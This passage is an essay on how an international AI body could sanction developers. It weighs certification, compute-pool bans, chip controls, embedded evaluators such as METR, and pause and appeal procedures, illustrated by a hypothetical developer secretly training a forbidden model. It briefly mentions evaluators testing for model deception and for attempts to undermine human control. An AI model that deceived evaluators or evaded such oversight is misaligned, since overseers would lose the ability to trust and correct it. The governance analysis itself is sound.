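An AI body could certify companies that met its safety standards and withdraw the certificate from those that broke them. It could do this by itself, as the board of the UN carbon-credit scheme did when it suspended auditors. But those auditors needed the board's approval, whereas an AI company would lose business only if governments or customers required the certificate.

So far, companies mostly don't need a certificate that an international AI body could withhold. They can already get one under ISO/IEC 42001, an international standard for how an organisation manages its AI systems, but *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) points out that this is not a harmonised standard. In the EU, regulators presume that a product complies with the law if it follows a harmonised standard. A company with an ISO/IEC 42001 certificate gets no such presumption and still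 has to show that it complies.

*Aiming for AI Interoperability* (2026) argues for giving certificates more weight. Certified companies could enter foreign markets more easily and would not have to prove the same things again in every country. Governments could help by favouring certified systems when they buy AI. Two international networks, IAF and ILAC, already help countries accept one another's certificates for other products, but someone would have to extend them to AI. In November 2026, *Frontier AI Safety and Governance 2026* proposed scoring countries partly on whether their accreditation body belongs to one of these networks and whether they have rules for market access by foreign AI services.

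Customers might sometimes demand a certificate even if no law required one. Trager and colleagues mention the Forest Stewardship Council, whose certifiers audit individual firms and whose label can raise the price of wood. A hospital or an insurer might pay more for a certified AI system. If enough buyers cared about the certificate, the body could punish a company by withholding it, without asking any government. The body would need years to build its reputation, and a developer with a much better model could probably sell it without the certificate.

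If states backed them, certificates could threaten even the largest developers, which sell worldwide and can't replace a lost market by building another data centre. But a state that relies on a developer's models would be reluctant to ban that developer. Kenya has struggled to loosen Webmasters' control of a single website for public services. A ban would be much more painful for a country whose banks and ministries all ran on one company's AI.

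### Testing and security information

The fifth resource, safety and security information, is the easiest to share. An international body could collect warnings about attacks on AI companies, or ways of testing whether a model would help someone make a biological weapon, and share them only with members in good standing.

Safety and security information would be a poor thing to withhold. If the body didn't tell a debarred company about a new way to steal models, a thief might steal the company's model and use it against everybody. Withholding a good safety test would also make the company's next model more dangerous. Information also leaks easily, and a debarred company could hire someone who had seen it. The body would do better to share urgent warnings with every developer and reserve only minor benefits, such as early access to research, for those that followed the rules.

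Large developers would lose little if the body stopped sharing information with them, because they run their own tests and have their own security teams. Other members of the scheme might depend on them for much of that information.

### A start-up and a leading developer

A ban deters a company from cheating only if the expected loss from the ban is greater than the gain from cheating.

A hypothetical start-up gets 200,000 free GPU-hours a year from an international pool, worth $600,000 at an assumed market price of $3 an hour. The pool requires safety tests that would cost the start-up $100,000. The start-up is tempted to fake them, which would carry a 10% risk of a three-year ban.

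The leading developer is based on Anthropic, which makes the Claude models. *Anthropic's growth slowed and costs jumped in the third quarter* (Nolan, 2026) reports that the company took in $17 billion in the third quarter of 2026. Its adjusted operating margin, which leaves out share-based pay and some charitable charges, was 15%. Suppose faking the tests would let such a company release a model early and add 5% to one quarter's revenue. It would gain $850 million in revenue, or about $128 million in profit. Suppose also that it uses as much of the pool as the start-up does.

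| | Start-up | Leading developer |
|---|---|---|
| Cost of replacing the compute for three years | $1.8 million | $1.8 million |
| Expected loss at a 10% chance of sanction | $180,000 | $180,000 |
| Gain from cheating | $100,000 | $128 million |

The ban deters the start-up, and may hurt it more than the table shows, because the start-up may have to close if it can't raise $1.8 million to rent chips from a cloud company. Anthropic, by contrast, took in $1.8 million about every 14 minutes in the third quarter.

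A leading developer might not use the pool. Nolan reports that Anthropic has committed to spend about $895 billion, mostly on compute and infrastructure, and is building up its own dedicated capacity. So the body would have the least power over the companies most likely to build the most dangerous models.

### What exclusion by the Pentagon did to Anthropic

In 2026 the US government, a very large customer, tried to exclude Anthropic, a leading AI developer. Anthropic had refused to let the government use its models for all lawful purposes because it feared these would include mass surveillance of Americans and fully autonomous weapons. In February President Trump said he had ordered every federal agency to stop using the company's technology (Nolan 2026, *Anthropic’s S-1 risk factors include human extinction*). The Pentagon also designated Anthropic a supply-chain risk.

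Anthropic's direct loss from the cancelled contract was fairly small. Minevich (2026), in *Anthropic just sued the Pentagon*, puts the contract at $200 million, roughly what the company took in every 26 hours during the third quarter.

The company was more worried about its other customers. It said in its lawsuit that the government's actions had put contracts with private firms in doubt, according to Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic Sues US Government Over Supply Chain Risk Label*. Its finance chief, Krishna Rao, estimated in court that hundreds of millions of dollars in 2026 revenue were at risk from Pentagon work alone, according to The Standard's *Anthropic executives say Pentagon blacklisting could hit billions in sales harm reputation*. He said the loss across the whole business could reach "multiple billions", depending on how broadly customers interpreted the government's actions.

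Anthropic's revenue kept growing anyway, from $11.6 billion in the second quarter to $17 billion in the third, compared with $1.4 billion in the third quarter of 2025. Rao had also warned that investors might lose confidence, but Anthropic's *Amendment No. 3 to Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), filed in November, describes a plan to sell about 801 million new shares at $70 to $78 each, which would raise roughly $56 billion to $62.5 billion before fees.

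The designation may still have harmed Anthropic, which might have grown faster without it. Rao's estimates aren't a reliable measure of the harm, because he made them early in the dispute and a high figure helped the company's case.

The courts also left customers unsure whether the designation would last. In August, a federal judge in California called the government's actions unlawful retaliation (Kelley, 2026, *Judge rules Anthropic supply chain risk designation was ‘illegal and baseless’*). In September, an appeals court in Washington upheld the designation (ABC News, 2026, *Federal appeals court upholds Pentagon designation of Anthropic as supply chain risk*). Anthropic has asked the full court to rehear the case, and still warns investors that customers may delay purchases or demand extra protection in their contracts.

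Customers might react more strongly to a ban by an AI body than they did to the Pentagon's action against Anthropic. The Pentagon punished Anthropic over the terms on which it would sell its models, and a bank that used Claude to write software had no particular reason to think worse of the company. If a respected international body found that a developer had faked its safety tests, the same bank might well look for another supplier. Still, the Anthropic case suggests that a leading developer can withstand losing even a very powerful customer if that customer provides only a small share of its revenue.

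### Would a bigger pool or joint control of chips work?

The best argument for a bigger pool is that leading developers don't always have enough compute. In the third quarter Anthropic bought some under short-term commitments, which it said cost significantly more than its multi-year deals. Nolan reports that its adjusted margin fell from 19% to 15%, largely for this reason. Four percentage points of $17 billion in revenue is $680 million. A pool offering the same compute at long-term prices might have saved Anthropic nearly that much in one quarter.

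In the example above, a ban would have to cost the developer about $1.3 billion to deter it. Losing cheap compute would cost it $680 million a quarter, so a six-month ban would be just enough.

So a compute pool could provide real leverage over a leading developer, at least during a shortage. But it would have to be enormous, and governments would have to spend billions of dollars supplying compute to some of the world's richest companies in order to threaten to withdraw it later. The leverage might also be temporary, since Anthropic expects to replace its short-term compute with cheaper long-term capacity as its own infrastructure comes online.

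Joint control of chips would be far more powerful. Suppose a company like Anthropic could get no new chips for a year, and its revenue stayed at $17 billion a quarter instead of rising by $5.4 billion each quarter. Over the year it would lose $54 billion in revenue, or about $8.1 billion in profit at a 15% margin. Even at a 10% chance of sanction, the expected loss would be about $810 million, more than six times the gain from cheating.

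The real loss would probably be smaller, because the developer could keep using its existing chips, run its models more efficiently or raise its prices. It could also rent chips from a cloud company, unless the ban covered cloud companies too. But the threat would be strong enough to work even if the estimate were several times too high.

To make the threat credible, the states that control the supply of chips would have to agree in advance to enforce the body's findings. Trager and colleagues propose requiring a country to write the trade restrictions into its own law before it can be certified. Enforcement would then be the default, and states would have to act together to avoid it. Trager and colleagues also cite research showing that treaties with a trade component are much more likely to achieve their aims.

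The five development banks have made a similar bargain, and it works partly because each gives up so little. When the African Development Bank debars a road builder, the World Bank loses one bidder. If the United States cut off a leading AI developer, it would damage its own economy and perhaps its armed forces. The Pentagon's treatment of Anthropic shows that the US government will punish such a company when the two are in a dispute. It is much less likely to do so at an international body's request, especially as it is already helping The Metals Company bypass one such body.

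## How would an AI body judge a company and enforce the result?

An AI body that ran a shared pool of compute could copy most of the World Bank's procedure, but it would have to work much faster. A contested case at the Bank often takes more than a year, while training a large AI model takes a few months. At that pace, a developer that broke the rules would finish its model long before the body reached a decision, and could then use it without the pool.

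In a hypothetical case, several states own a data centre, and an international body decides who may use it. A developer called Halden gets 10,000 chips for 100 days to train a model that forecasts the weather. The body's terms require general-purpose models to pass safety tests during training but exempt weather models. Halden secretly trains a general-purpose model instead. On day 40, one of its employees tells the body.

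### The terms of access

The Bank's way of getting consent would work well for an AI body. Halden would accept the body's rules by opening an account, just as a builder accepts the Bank's rules by bidding. The terms could copy the Bank's definition of fraud, give inspectors the right to audit any run, and make refusing an audit a separate offence.

The body would start with better evidence than the Bank usually has, because it operates the machines and can measure how many chips Halden used and for how long. But a weather model and a chatbot can take the same number of chips for the same number of days. Inspectors would have to look at the training data, the code or the model itself to tell them apart.

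Those records are much more sensitive than a builder's. Little harm follows if a Bank auditor loses a copy of an invoice, but if an inspector loses a copy of Halden's model, a competitor or a hostile government could run it. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) gives compute and training information as examples of material too commercially sensitive to publish.

### What inspectors could see

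Leading developers have let outsiders look at such records, though on the developers' own terms. In September 2026 Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, promised outside evaluators ongoing, employee-like access. In October the company began giving it to six people from METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models. According to *Anthropic дозволяє незалежним дослідникам зазирнути «під капот» з доступом на рівні співробітників* (Сизов, 2026), they have company laptops, office space and roughly the same internal tools as Anthropic's own risk teams. Anthropic cannot veto what METR publishes. It can demand redactions only in narrow categories fixed in advance, such as customer data and model architectures, and METR may say publicly whether it finds them justified.

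METR had been working inside Anthropic since August, studying how much AI is speeding up the company's research. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports that the team was equivalent to about two and a half full-time people. Over eleven weeks, they held about 15 interviews and reviewed internal data, including figures on training compute. Halden's inspectors would need similar access.

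For this study, however, Anthropic could redact anything that was not already public. It removed most of the evidence METR had found most informative, according to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). METR could still publish its main conclusions, disclose that Anthropic had redacted material and say whether its findings depended on that material.

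A British parliamentary committee then asked for the full report. In a letter of 4 December, White (2026), Anthropic's head of UK and Ireland, refused, saying the missing material could speed up other developers. White accepted that this made METR's work hard to verify. Byrne (2026), the committee's chair, replied the same day, asking for a copy in confidence by 11 December.

OpenAI allows outside assessors less access. Its *Our first phase of embedded assessments* names Apollo Research, Goodfire, METR and Transluce as the assessors. Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) describes a team of six that will spend four months inside the company, with access limited by agreed rules. Transluce's six-week pilot covers the company's internal tests for behaviour such as deception (*Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI*). OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman,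 had promised employee-level access, but the programme falls short of that, according to NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) and Mowshowitz's *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (2026).

So the body could probably get inspectors into Halden's offices to read the records, but it could hardly publish what they found. At the Bank, INT sometimes withholds evidence from the accused company. Halden would already know all the evidence and could defend itself, but it would want everyone else kept from seeing it. The appeal panel would have to read the records in a secure room, and the published decision would leave out some of the evidence. METR's report includes a table of the important evidence it could and could not discuss. If the body published a similar table with each decision, outsiders would at least know how much they had to take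 on trust.

These arrangements probably show the companies at their most cooperative, because the evaluators study risk and cannot punish anyone. The companies can also end the evaluators' access. Gyges (2026) argues in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* that METR is not, partly because Anthropic can revoke whatever authority METR has and partly because METR's staff are too close to the people they evaluate. Ruberry (2026) reports in *Anthropic skirts UK safety review amid rising AI transparency concerns* that in September Anthropic declined to submit its latest model to a leading British safety institute for testing.

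Halden could not refuse so easily, because it would lose its chips if it shut the inspectors out. But the body would have to recruit inspectors from the same small field as METR, so some would have friends at the companies they inspected.

### What the body could prove

The Bank decides whether misconduct is more likely than not. That test would work for Halden, because an inspector could quickly tell whether its training data consisted of weather records or of general text and code.

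Many disputes about AI safety are much less clear. Cotra (2026) points out in *Evidence about risk should be transparent* that companies do not make standardised claims about risk that outsiders can cleanly verify or refute. There is also no settled way to measure whether a model might try to undermine human control.

Even evaluators with good access can be uncertain. METR wrote its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) after reading the private version of a report that Anthropic had published in August. METR agreed with Anthropic that the risk of catastrophe from the models was low, but thought it plausible that the models had already crossed the company's early warning threshold. An AI body that banned a developer for misjudging such a threshold would be punishing one side of a disagreement between experts.

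The body would do better to punish false statements of fact, such as those about the type of model, the size of the run or the result of a test. These are easier to check, which is also the main reason most of the Bank's cases involve fraud.

### Stopping the run in time

On the Bank's timetable, the body would decide too late, more than a year after Halden had finished training its model. Suppose the body investigated for a month and issued its notice a month after that, on day 100, the same day Halden finishes training. If Halden then used the 90 days that the Bank allows for an appeal, and the appeal took the Bank's average of about ten months, the panel would decide around day 500.

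The Bank can suspend a company before an investigation ends, but only if INT already has sufficient evidence. On day 40 the AI body has only one employee's word. A wrongful suspension is also slow to undo. Under the Bank's deadlines for objections, an innocent developer could lose 60 days of a 100-day booking.

A much shorter pause would suit AI better. Engineers regularly save copies of a model during training, so Halden could resume from the latest copy and would lose time but little work. For a body that weighs only costs and benefits, a pause is worthwhile if:

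*chance the accusation is true × harm prevented > chance it is false × cost of the pause*

Suppose the accusation has a 20% chance of being true. A pause is then worthwhile only if the harm it would prevent from a guilty developer is more than four times what it would cost an innocent one. At an assumed $3 per chip-hour, renting 10,000 chips elsewhere would cost an innocent Halden about $10 million for two weeks or $263 million for a year. A two-week pause would therefore have to prevent more than about $40 million of harm, and a year's suspension more than $1 billion.

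Nobody can say with much confidence how much harm an untested model would do. But on balance, it is better to pause early, on fairly weak evidence, and then decide quickly.

The pause could cost Halden more than the rent if a competitor released a similar model first. Some competitors might send in false complaints for this reason, so before pausing anything, inspectors should look at the training data, which might take a day or two. A member of the appeal panel could hear both sides within two weeks, and the pause would end automatically unless that member extended it. If Halden were innocent, the body could compensate it with extra time on the chips, whereas the Bank offers no compensation.

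### The finished model

Debarment keeps a builder from winning new contracts, but if Halden has already trained its model, it can copy the model to rented machines and sell access throughout the ban.

The body could prevent this by keeping the model on its own machines until it had cleared the run. A model with a trillion parameters (the numbers that training adjusts) takes up about two terabytes at two bytes each, and the operator of a well-guarded data centre should notice someone copying that much out. But Halden would have to leave its most valuable property with a body that foreign governments control. A small developer that cannot afford its own chips might agree, but a large one probably would not.

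If Halden had already removed the model, the body would need a national authority to order its deletion. The US Federal Trade Commission issued a similar order in 2021, when it made Everalbum, a photo-storage company, delete models it had developed using its customers' pictures. A settlement might be quicker. Halden could hand over the model for testing in return for a shorter ban, much as the Bank shortens bans for companies that cooperate.

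The Bank's rule on successors lets a ban follow a company's business to a new owner. The AI body would also need a rule like this, but broader, so that a ban follows the model as well. Otherwise Halden could sell the model to a company with a clean record, which could then improve it on the pool's chips.

### Getting other providers to enforce the ban

Suppose the body bans Halden for three years. Halden can apply to another public pool the following week, unless the pools have agreed to enforce one another's bans, as the five development banks did in 2010.

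States could sign such an agreement for the pools they own. It would keep the banks' basic bargain of automatic enforcement in return for minimum standards of fairness. A threshold of about three months would make more sense than the banks' one year, because in a year Halden could complete three runs of 100 days. The banks also trusted one another's procedures fairly well before they signed, but it is hard to imagine the United States and China enforcing each other's AI bans without reviewing them first.

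But public pools are small, and Halden could rent chips from a cloud company. The body could publish its list of banned developers and let each cloud company decide alone whether to serve them, as the Asian Infrastructure Investment Bank decided alone to use the five banks' list. A company is generally free to turn away a customer, but if Amazon, Google and Microsoft agreed with one another to refuse Halden, a court might treat this as an illegal boycott. All three also make AI models, so Halden could argue that they were using the ban to get rid of a competitor.

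A lawsuit filed on 18 September 2026 gives some idea of the risk. Four people who pay for ChatGPT, Claude, Grok or Gemini sued OpenAI, Anthropic, SpaceXAI and Google in a federal court in California, and want to represent subscribers across the country. They claim that the companies illegally agreed to slow down AI development, which would make subscriptions less valuable (Huamani, 2026, *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement*). They say most of the coordination took place on 12 September. That day Amodei published an essay calling for companies to slow down together, and leaders of the other three publicly agreed. The plaintiffs don't object to a company slowing down on its own. The court appears not to have ruled by early December.

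The plaintiffs may struggle to show that public replies to an essay amount to an agreement. Halden would not have this problem if it sued cloud companies that had signed a mutual enforcement pact, because the agreement would be in writing. It could also easily show its losses. The cloud companies could argue that the ban protected the public, but they would be taking a considerable legal risk to enforce someone else's rules.

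Amodei had asked the US government for a narrow waiver that would let companies discuss safety, while Altman saw no need to wait for one. A waiver for discussions might not cover a joint refusal to serve a customer. It would be safer for countries to pass laws requiring cloud companies to enforce the body's bans, because the companies would then be obeying the law instead of an agreement among themselves. The United States is unlikely to pass such a law soon. Fortune's *Lawsuit claims Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google violated antitrust laws* (2026) reports that President Trump has rejected the industry's calls for regulation.

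### Who would review the body's decisions?

Without immunity, any member state with a sympathetic judge could put pressure on the body. Halden's home government could encourage a lawsuit in its own courts, and the court could order the body to reopen the account or hand over a whistleblower's name. If the body had full immunity, Halden would have no court to turn to, just like a company that the World Bank debars. The body could keep its immunity in general and still let somebody else review its bans.

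**An outside panel** like the Sanctions Board would be the quickest option. Its members could stay on call, learn how training runs work and read secret records in the body's own building. The Sanctions Board's rulings against the Bank's investigators show that such a panel can be independent in practice. But the body would choose the members and write their rules, so a developer that had just lost a $72 million training run might doubt the panel's independence despite the Bank's record.

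**National courts** have the best claim to independence, because the body would not appoint or pay the judges. They can also order compensation and have experience with trade secrets. But an AI body might have to deal with courts in dozens of countries, and those courts could disagree. Even within the United States, two courts reached opposite results on the Pentagon's parallel designations of Anthropic within about a month. The Supreme Court of Canada had a similar concern about the World Bank's staff when it upheld the Bank's immunity in the Padma Bridge case.

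**Arbitration** would give the two sides equal influence over who decides. Halden would choose one arbitrator, the body would choose another, and those two would choose the third. The hearing could be private, and the access terms could set deadlines. International organisations already accept arbitration in many of their commercial contracts, so the body would not have to invent much. But arbitration is expensive for a small company, and other developers would learn nothing from the awards if they stayed secret.

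A panel member is the best choice for deciding on a pause, because appointing three arbitrators would take too long while 10,000 chips sat idle. Arbitration looks better for a final ban. The body would give up some control, but developers would have more reason to trust the result, and the body could publish a redacted version of each award. The body would have to waive its immunity in advance for any money the arbitrators awarded, or Halden could win its case and still be unable to collect.
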